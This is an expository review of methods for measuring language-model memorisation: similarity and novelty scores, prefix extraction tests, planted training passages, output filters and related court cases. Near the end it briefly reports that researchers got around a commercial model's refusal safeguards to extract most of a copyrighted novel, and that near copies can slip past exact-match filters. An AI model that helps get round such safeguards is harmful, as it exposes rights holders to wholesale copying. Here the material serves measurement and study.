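*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) shows that a high similarity score can be badly misleading. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues gave four open models 11,515 questions posted on the forum r/AskReddit in September 2025. They compared each answer with a summary of the human replies that one of the models had written in a separate run. The models had probably never seen the threads, so they had little opportunity to copy.

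Cosine similarity between answers and summaries averaged between 99.1 and 99.5 per cent, depending on the model. BLEU-1, which counts only single words, was between 0.6 and 7.6 per cent. Krishnappa and colleagues interpret the gap as large-scale paraphrase, with the models preserving the meaning of the human replies in different words.

Their own examples do not support that reading. For a question about the strangest unsolved mystery, a model answered with the disappearance of Amelia Earhart. The summary mentioned the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing television remote, among others, but not Earhart, and the pair still scored 99.52 per cent. For a question about the words people say most often at work, a bare list beginning "Hello, thanks, please" scored 97.95 per cent against a summary that only described the kinds of replies people had given.

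An answer that names a different mystery isn't a paraphrase. The entailment classifier gave a more believable result. It classed only 3 to 9 per cent of the answers as implying the summary or following from it, and 86 to 90 per cent as neither implying nor contradicting it.

The scoring partly explains both ends of the 90-point gap. The researchers represented each text by the average of its token vectors from a model called RoBERTa, and such averages probably point in much the same direction for almost any English prose. BLEU also penalises short outputs, and the prompt asked for fewer than 50 words. Comparing each answer with the summary for an unrelated question would show how much of the 99 per cent depended on using the right summary. If unrelated pairs also scored 97 or 98, only one or two points would separate them from the correct pairs.

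Medical models show a milder form of the same problem. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 7B and Meditron 7B, a version of Llama 2 7B further trained on medical text. They gave the models the first 50 tokens of medical documents and compared the continuations with the originals.

| Continuations of clinical guidelines | Llama 2 7B | Meditron 7B |
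|---|---|---|
| Matches of at least 30 consecutive tokens | 1.23 per cent | 10.48 per cent |
| ROUGE-L | 0.200 | 0.279 |
| BERT-based similarity | 0.668 | 0.711 |

The rate of long matches rose more than eightfold with the extra training, while the similarity score rose by 0.04. Most of that score reflects what any continuation of a medical guideline would share with the real one. Looser measures found up to twice as many possible cases of memorisation as exact matching, including passages with the same meaning in a different word order. They are useful for finding candidates, but someone still has to decide which ones are copies.

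### Novelty measured against the whole training corpus

A semantic score is easier to interpret beside the score of human writing that the model has never seen. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, used this comparison with SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. They define the novelty of an output y as its distance from the most similar document d in the training corpus C:

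novelty(y) = the smallest value of 1 − cosine similarity(y, d), over all d in C

An output that paraphrases a training document should get a low novelty score even if the two share no n-gram. The program first cuts the corpus into chunks of 512 tokens and uses embeddings to find the 100 chunks most similar to the output. It then divides the output into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens and compares each piece with those chunks, using a slower model that aligns individual tokens. Finally, it divides each piece's score by the median score of comparable human text. The embeddings and indexes take up about 20 terabytes.

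Suppose the median for human text is 0.60 and a piece of the model's output scores 0.66. Dividing 0.66 by 0.60 gives a calibrated score of 1.1, so the output is 10 per cent closer to the training data than typical human writing. The raw score would be hard to interpret on its own, because raw scores vary with the length and subject of the text.

For open-ended writing, the human baseline was 1,210 long documents from Reddit and scientific papers, none from the training sets. The models continued the first 1,000 tokens of each document. SmolLM's calibrated scores were close to 1, and SmolLM2's were slightly higher. With no text to continue, both families stayed closer to their training data, especially in short pieces. These scores mostly fell as the pieces grew longer. Versions trained further to follow instructions were more novel than the base models, which agrees with what Chen and colleagues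 found for Tulu using n-grams.

Nonsense would also count as novel, because it is far from anything in the corpus. To avoid this, Davydov and colleagues kept only correct or adequate answers in their tests on mathematics, factual questions and rewriting. A high score is harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that models draw on their training data over longer stretches than n-gram studies had found, but the score shows only that a similar document exists, not that the model learned anything from it. The baseline of 1 comes from human writers who had no access to the corpus, so a good deal of similarity arises without copying from it.

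### Fewer exact copies, more similar ones

A method that stops a model from repeating text exactly may still let it repeat the content. Chen and colleagues' paraphrase training is designed to allow this.

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, tested a different method that does not change the model's weights. As the model generates text, the software checks its internal values for a pattern associated with recall, and adjusts those values only where the pattern is strong. The researchers applied the method at several strengths to Pythia 2.8B and sorted the outputs into three groups: exact reproductions of the training text, other outputs with a cosine similarity to it above 0.8, and outputs that were less similar. The last column of the table combines the first two groups.

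| Strength of the adjustment | Exact copy | Similar in meaning only | Exact or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 per cent | 30.7 per cent | 84.2 per cent |
| 1 | 24.8 per cent | 35.6 per cent | 60.4 per cent |
| 3 | 14.1 per cent | 29.9 per cent | 44.0 per cent |
| 30 | 4.6 per cent | 19.8 per cent | 24.4 per cent |

At the weakest setting, exact copies fell by 28.7 percentage points and outputs that were only similar rose by 4.9 points. The combined share of exact and similar outputs fell by just over a quarter, but counting exact copies alone would have suggested that memorisation had more than halved. Stronger settings reduced both groups, but may have made the writing somewhat worse.

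The rise from 30.7 to 35.6 per cent may not be a rise in paraphrase, because the middle group also contains near-verbatim copies. An output with one changed word fails the exact test but easily passes the similarity test. At strength 1, outputs shared an average of 54.5 per cent of their 4-grams with the original. If every 4-gram in the exact copies matched, the remaining outputs must have averaged about 39 per cent, far more than a full paraphrase would share. Zhang and colleagues also caution that the similarity test can't distinguish leaked training content from legitimate similarity. An edit-tolerant score for the middle group would at least separate near copies from outputs that share only meaning.

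### Plot, character and style

A novel can copy the events of another without copying any of its sentences. CopyBench, a 2024 benchmark, was an early attempt to measure this in language models. It tested for copied events and characters as well as literal copying. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) report in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* that the amount of copying CopyBench found varied with the specificity of the prompt and the length of the output.

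Scharrenberg and Sun developed PSALM, a set of ten evaluators based on European copyright law. They argue that infringement in Europe can extend to narrative structure, characters and stylistic choices even when no wording matches. Six evaluators compare writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, sequence of scenes and world-building. The other four check for possible defences: parody, pastiche, quotation, and stock elements that any work in the genre might contain.

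Each evaluator asks a judge model, GPT-5-nano, several narrower questions. For plot, these include questions about the chain of events, the turning points and the order of telling. The judge then weighs its answers and picks one of five levels, from clearly different (0) to nearly identical (1). Specific details count for more than general ones, so sharing a detailed sequence of events matters more than sharing a climax near the end.

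The researchers checked the evaluators on 50 pairs of texts that they had built to represent the five levels. At least 92 per cent of each evaluator's scores fell within 0.1 of the intended level. The evaluators can therefore recover the distinctions their designers had in mind, in examples the designers wrote themselves. A court or a literary scholar might still disagree with the scores, and Scharrenberg and Sun say that legal experts still need to validate them.

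They then trained Llama 3.2 1B on about 500 passages of pre-1900 Dutch literature, translated into modern Dutch and English. The table shows the average English scores for the works that the model would later have to unlearn.

| Group of measures | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Literal overlap (exact match, BLEU, ROUGE-L) | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Style and narrative voice | 0.18 | 1.00 |
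| Characters, plot, scenes and world | 0.21 | 0.99 |

The trained model was reproducing memorised passages word for word. An exact copy of a story has the same plot, characters and style as the original, so the near-perfect scores in the last two rows give no information beyond the first row. They are not evidence that a model learned an author's style without memorising the words.

The unlearning stage is more informative because it removed the exact copies. BLEU and ROUGE-L fell to between 0.15 and 0.20, while the scores for style and narrative voice fell to between 0.25 and 0.35, still above the model's starting scores. Scharrenberg and Sun interpret the difference as a trace of the training that unlearning did not remove.

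The prompts may also explain some of the similarity. Before training, the model received general scenarios and themes. Afterwards, it received the questions from the training set, which asked for a scene in the style of a particular work or author and mentioned characters, settings or events from the passage. A model that had never read the book could use those details to score above zero for character and plot. Giving the untrained model the same questions would show how much of the remaining similarity came from the prompt.

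### Learning a fact and copying a passage

Even a paraphrase can come from memorisation. A model that has memorised an article may restate it in other words because a filter, an instruction or further training steers it away from the original wording. But a model may also produce the same sentence because it has learned the fact from a hundred pages, and learning facts this way is a large part of what people want models to do.

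Li and colleagues make a similar distinction for medicine and apply it even to text that the model repeats exactly. They call accurate recall of drug information or clinical guidelines beneficial, recall of standard disclaimers uninformative, and recall of patients' details harmful. A similarity score can't sort outputs into these groups, because a correct dose and a patient's diagnosis may match their sources equally well.

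Evidence that a model drew on a particular text has to come from content it could not easily have learned elsewhere. If a chatbot says that cracks in a sea wall have closed the old port to cruise ships, any news report of the closure could be the source. But if a press release about the closure wrongly put the wall on the eastern side, and the chatbot repeats the mistake, the information almost certainly came from the release or something derived from it. An unusual selection of minor details, given in the same order as in the release, is weaker evidence.

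Researchers can plant such details deliberately. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues invented records for 100 named customers, each with an email address, a phone number and an account number, and mixed them into the training data of Qwen2.5 7B. They trained separate models with one, three or eight copies of each record. When asked, the models gave all three details for none of the customers after training on one copy, 77 per cent after three and all of them after eight. With three copies, the rate was almost the same when the researchers reworded the request. The phone numbers were fictional, so a model that gave the right number for a person must have learned it from the planted records, whatever the surrounding words.

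The same approach could test for copied stories. A researcher could write a story with 20 arbitrary details, train one model with it and an otherwise identical model without it, and ask both for a story on the same theme. If the first model's story contained 12 of the details and the second's contained one, that would be evidence that the first model had used content from the researcher's story, even if the two stories shared no n-grams.

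That would still not separate learned facts from copied expression, so a third model could be trained on a plain list of the story's facts. If the first model repeated the story's order of events, emphasis and metaphors more often than the third, it would have retained some of the author's choices as well as the information. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model this way, so they have to rely on distinctive errors and details, or on comparisons with works published after the model's training. A persuasive example of either is much harder to find than a matching run of words.

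## Why a low score does not show that little was memorised

A newspaper article is a finished text, so its overlap with a press release doesn't change, and the only doubt about a zero score is whether the matcher had the right release. A language model gives different text for each prompt, and often for the same prompt asked twice, so an overlap score describes only a sample of its output. A model that can reproduce a whole novel may still score zero if the sample comes from a thousand requests for recipes.

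### The prefix test

Researchers test what a model can reproduce by prompting it with text from its training data. The standard test takes 100 consecutive tokens from a training document and gives the model the first 50, called the prefix. The passage counts as extractable if the model produces the next 50 exactly. Other tests use different lengths. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) mentions tests with prefixes of up to 500 tokens, and the developers of Pythia used 32 tokens for both the prefix and the continuation.

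Most of these tests generate one continuation by always taking the most likely next token, a procedure called greedy decoding. It takes little compute and gives the same output every time. But chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, and either method can reproduce memorised text that the other misses.

Suppose a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.912, making it the most likely token at each step. Greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, while random sampling succeeds with probability 0.912^50, or about 1 per cent. Now suppose 49 of the correct tokens have a probability of 0.999 and the other has 0.4, while an incorrect token in the same position has 0.6. Greedy decoding picks the incorrect token and fails every time, while random sampling succeeds about 38 per cent of the time.

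Hayes and colleagues found a case of the second kind in Pythia 12B. Greedy decoding got the first 36 tokens of a continuation right but missed the next one, which was only the second most likely. Given that token, every later correct token would have been the most likely. Random sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step had a 16.2 per cent chance of reproducing the whole continuation.

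If a model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one copy in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

| Probability per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.2 per cent | 83 per cent | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 63 per cent | almost certain |
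| 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 63 per cent |

Anyone with the weights can calculate p, the chance that the model produces a passage, by multiplying the token probabilities. Outsiders testing a commercial chatbot usually can't see those probabilities, so they have to sample its output. If a passage has a 1 per cent chance of appearing on each attempt, Cooper and colleagues estimate that a tester needs about 300 attempts to be 95 per cent sure of seeing it at least once.

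Hayes and colleagues compared the two approaches on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent of the passages from Pythia 2.8B, but random picking could reach 9.04 per cent with enough attempts. The figures for Pythia 12B were 3.07 and 16.07 per cent. The greedy test can also rank two models in the wrong order. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under random picking at every number of attempts.

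The greedy rate can also be higher than the rate an occasional user will see. With Pythia 2.8B, the share of passages with at least a 50% chance of appearing approached the greedy rate only after more than 17 attempts per passage.

Given so many attempts, a model might eventually produce a passage by luck. To check this, Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia on emails from a spam collection it had not been trained on. With 500,000 attempts per passage, only 0.3 per cent of these emails had a 90 per cent chance of appearing, compared with 4.4 per cent of the training emails. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) objects that this one small test on a small model was then used to support claims about much larger ones. The later comparisons with unseen Wikipedia passages, described above, are better evidence, at least for 50-token continuations.

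Even with repeated sampling, the prefix test checks for only one continuation. Barmina and colleagues' extraction prompts produced long matches with the training corpus in roughly a tenth of outputs, but only 1.0 to 2.2 per cent of the outputs contained the document's true 50-token continuation. Most of the copied text therefore came from other documents, and an ordinary prefix test would have counted those outputs as failures. With ten outputs per prefix, 21.1 to 35.9 per cent of prefixes led to at least one long match.

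Barmina and colleagues separate what a model can reproduce (capability) from what it tends to reproduce when nobody is trying to extract anything (propensity). They combine the two in one score:

propensity score = rate with ordinary prompts / (rate with ordinary prompts + rate with prefixes)

The score is a ratio, so two models with the same score may have memorised very different amounts. A score of 0.5 means that both kinds of prompt produce equal amounts of copied text. Scores for near-verbatim copying were between 0.017 and 0.201 for everyday sentences and for unseen sentences close to the training data. The researchers warn that a low score doesn't show that a model can't reproduce a particular document.

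### Planting passages in the training data

Nobody knows how much memorised text there is to find in an existing model, so nobody can say how much a test has missed. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, avoided this problem by training open models in pairs, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with extra passages inserted. The eight main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

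The inserted material included 1,000-character passages from books and recent Wikipedia articles, invented biographies, chat logs and exam questions. The researchers randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The items with no copies serve as controls because they come from the same sources as the rest. To keep the counts accurate, the researchers first searched the web text for the longer items and removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with them. The insertions made up 0.08 per cent of the smaller training set and 0.016 per cent of the larger one.

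Repetition made a large difference. One test tried to tell inserted passages from controls by the probability the model assigned to them. The table shows its results on passages from little-read books for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the chance that the test ranks a random inserted passage above a random control, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

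| Copies inserted | Inserted passage ranked higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54 per cent |
| 4 | 56 per cent |
| 16 | 73 per cent |
| 64 | 99.6 per cent |
| 256 | 100 per cent |

A single copy left almost no trace that this test could detect, so a low score is sometimes right.

On nearly all the tests, memorisation grew more slowly with repetition when the training set was larger. A passage inserted 256 times appears about once in every 390 million tokens of the smaller set and once in every 2 billion of the larger. When the team inserted passages only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them, but passages inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than the same passages spread over the whole run. Larger models memorised text after fewer copies.

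How much memorisation the team found also depended on the test. They gave the models 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether the next 100 matched. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller set did no better on Wikipedia passages inserted four times than on passages it had never seen. A difference appeared only at 16 copies, although the model's probabilities already differed significantly at four. An overlap score can count only what a model writes, so it would have missed the effect of four copies.

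Wei and colleagues also ran a test that does not require the model to generate text. They took pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording and inserted one of each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. After training, they checked which version the model gave a higher probability. A model that had learned only the content should favour the inserted version about half the time. The rate rose above chance with as few as four copies. The test isolates memory for wording, which the paraphrase measures in the previous section could not do, but it works only as an average over many pairs, because the model has an even chance of favouring the inserted version of any one sentence by luck.

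The invented biographies show that how much can be recovered depends heavily on the prompt. Each biography gave a person's nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and a long identification code. When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography and the prompt included its preceding lines, attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller set recovered such details with close to 100 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name. The models could generate the identification code from the full preceding text, but they followed the name alone with a generic remark, so someone who tested only names would have wrongly concluded that the code had not been memorised.

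In another run, the team replaced the repeated biographies with differently worded versions of the same facts. At high repetition, the larger model trained on these versions recovered details from the name alone more often than the model trained on identical copies. The varied wording made the information easier to retrieve, even though it left less fixed text for a matcher to find.

### What developers report

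Some developers publish memorisation figures for their own models, but they rarely use the same test. The makers of Apertus, for example, used ROUGE-L.

In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. They took 965 documents from the last part of its training data, prompted the model with the first half of each and compared its continuation with the second half. Their main measure was ChrF++, a machine-translation score that counts the short runs of characters and words that two texts share. Average scores were low, but 51 documents scored above 45 out of 100, a level that in translation means rough but intelligible output. Of these, 23 were parallel translations, 13 were code and 6 were mathematics. One of the 51 was an Estonian medical text that appeared in the training data at least five times.

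The choice of documents makes this a fairly demanding test, because Hubble found that text seen late in training is the easiest to extract. The score is less demanding because it is an average over the whole continuation, so it hardly changes if a model copies 50 words exactly in the middle of a 1,000-word continuation.

In *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues used a stricter measure to test AMALIA 9B, a model for European Portuguese trained partly on an early version of their web corpus. They prompted it with the first halves of 1,000 documents and counted how many words of each continuation it got right before its first wrong word. The average was 0.7 words, 99 per cent of continuations scored six or fewer, and the longest run was 26. On this measure, a model that wrote "shut" for "close" as its first word and then copied the next two pages would score no better than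 one that had never seen the document.

The comparison with EuroLLM 9B, from which AMALIA was built, is more useful. EuroLLM had the same average, 0.7, and the same longest run, 26, so the extra training on the Portuguese corpus had no visible effect on this measure. But in a separate experiment in the same paper, AMALIA predicted the corpus text markedly better than EuroLLM did. AMALIA had learned a good deal from the corpus that the word count could not detect. The prediction scores don't show how much of that was memorised wording and how much was a general improvement in Portuguese.

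High scores can be just as hard to interpret, because they depend on the test. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) compared two ways of training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on biological data. One test gave each model a task description and the first eight tokens of an answer, then checked the next 16. The model given ordinary further training scored 42.4 per cent, and the one with a special memory component scored 49.7, a gap of about 7 points. When the same models had to fill in a hidden four-word phrase, they scored 22.6 and 56.5 per cent, a gap of about 34 points.

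| Model | Prompt | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 50 tokens of an email | next 50 tokens exactly right, greedy decoding | 3.07 per cent |
| TildeOpen 30B | first half of a document | ChrF++ above 45 | 51 of 965 documents |
| AMALIA 9B | first half of a document | matching words from the start | average 0.7, longest 26 |
| Memory component, 1.7B | task description and 8 tokens | next 16 tokens exactly right | 49.7 per cent |

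These results cannot be ranked against one another. The 49.7 per cent comes from short, formulaic entries about enzymes, which a model might partly guess, and the test had no unseen entries for comparison.

### Filters on live output

Developers also use overlap matching to stop copied text from reaching users. The table follows the companies' own documentation from 2025.

| Filter | Text it checks against | Minimum length | Action |
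|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | public code on GitHub | about 150 characters, including the code around the suggestion | hides the suggestion, or shows it with links to the matching code, depending on the user's setting |
| Google's Gemini API | not published | not published | stops the answer and gives "recitation" as the reason |
| Microsoft's protected-material detection | known lyrics, articles, recipes and selected web pages, plus an index of GitHub code | checks answers of at least 110 characters | labels or blocks the answer |

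Copilot's filter is the most like churnalism.com: it compares text against a known collection, sets a minimum match length, and lets a human decide what to do about a match. Microsoft's filter is more like the list of protected works described earlier, and it also misses works that aren't listed. Its code index stopped at April 2023, so it didn't detect matches to newer programs. Gemini's recitation check is the hardest to assess from outside because Google does not say how long a match must be.

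Filtering a model's output can lower its score while leaving its weights unchanged. Suppose a model copies a 200-character passage in five of every hundred answers, and each answer is 2,000 characters long. The average output share is 0.5 per cent. A filter that blocks every match of 150 characters or more reduces this to zero, the same score as a model that had memorised nothing. The score of a filtered product therefore depends partly on the filter. If the developer releases the weights, other people can run the model without the filter.

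Near copies can also get past an exact filter, as Ippolito and colleagues found with Copilot. Other safeguards train the model to refuse, and these can fail too. Ahmed and colleagues got around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered 95.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. An ordinary reader who asked for the book and was refused would have recorded an overlap of zero.

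### Matches as evidence in court

In November 2025, the Munich court gave the clearest ruling on what a match shows. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had obtained lyrics from ChatGPT with simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts but reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole, and that users are responsible for the output they request. The court compared the output with the lyrics and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It found infringing copies in the output and in the model. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

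Like researchers who find a long match, GEMA could infer memorisation because the model output the lyrics. In two American cases decided in June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors who sued had no comparable evidence. Ahmed and colleagues note that both judges remarked on the lack of compelling proof that the models could output the authors' books. Both courts held that the training was fair use, an exception to copyright for certain uses, though the *Kadrey* judge stressed that the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

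In *Bartz*, the authors did not claim that any infringing text had reached users, and the judge noted that Anthropic had placed filtering software between its model and the public. The judge assumed for the ruling that the model had retained compressed copies of the books, so the absence of copied output was not evidence about what the weights contained. In *Kadrey*, Meta's expert used prompts designed to extract the authors' books and got no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of them. That is evidence of limited extraction, but only for those books and those prompts. It doesn't apply to *Harry Potter*, which a later Llama model continued word for word.

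Whether the weights contain a copy could matter legally even if nobody ever sees it. Lemley and Cooper explain that if a model legally contains a copy of a book, then creating the model is an act of copying, and so is downloading it to another company's server. Fair use might still excuse both. If the model holds only information from which it can assemble the text when prompted, the output may infringe even though the model does not. The US Copyright Office takes the view that anything contained in a model's weights is a fixed copy, but Lemley and Cooper note that it cited no supporting case.

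American courts have been more willing to consider claims about specific output than claims about everything a model writes. A California judge dismissed the argument that all of a model's output infringes the books it was trained on. A New York court let the *Times* and other plaintiffs proceed with claims that some output was substantially similar to their works.

The news organisations asked for ChatGPT's conversation logs to find out how often it reproduces their articles. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI objected that nearly all of the conversations were irrelevant to the case and that producing them would invade users' privacy. The company describes regurgitation as a rare bug and says the *Times* got its examples by misusing the product.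 The *Times* argues that the examples show the models contain its articles and can supply them in place of the newspaper.

The logs provide evidence mainly about the first of these accounts. The disputed regurgitation rate of 0.00012 per cent, if it refers to conversations, would mean 24 in a sample of 20 million. A count like that could show that few users received *Times* articles, but not how many articles the model would continue if given the first paragraph.
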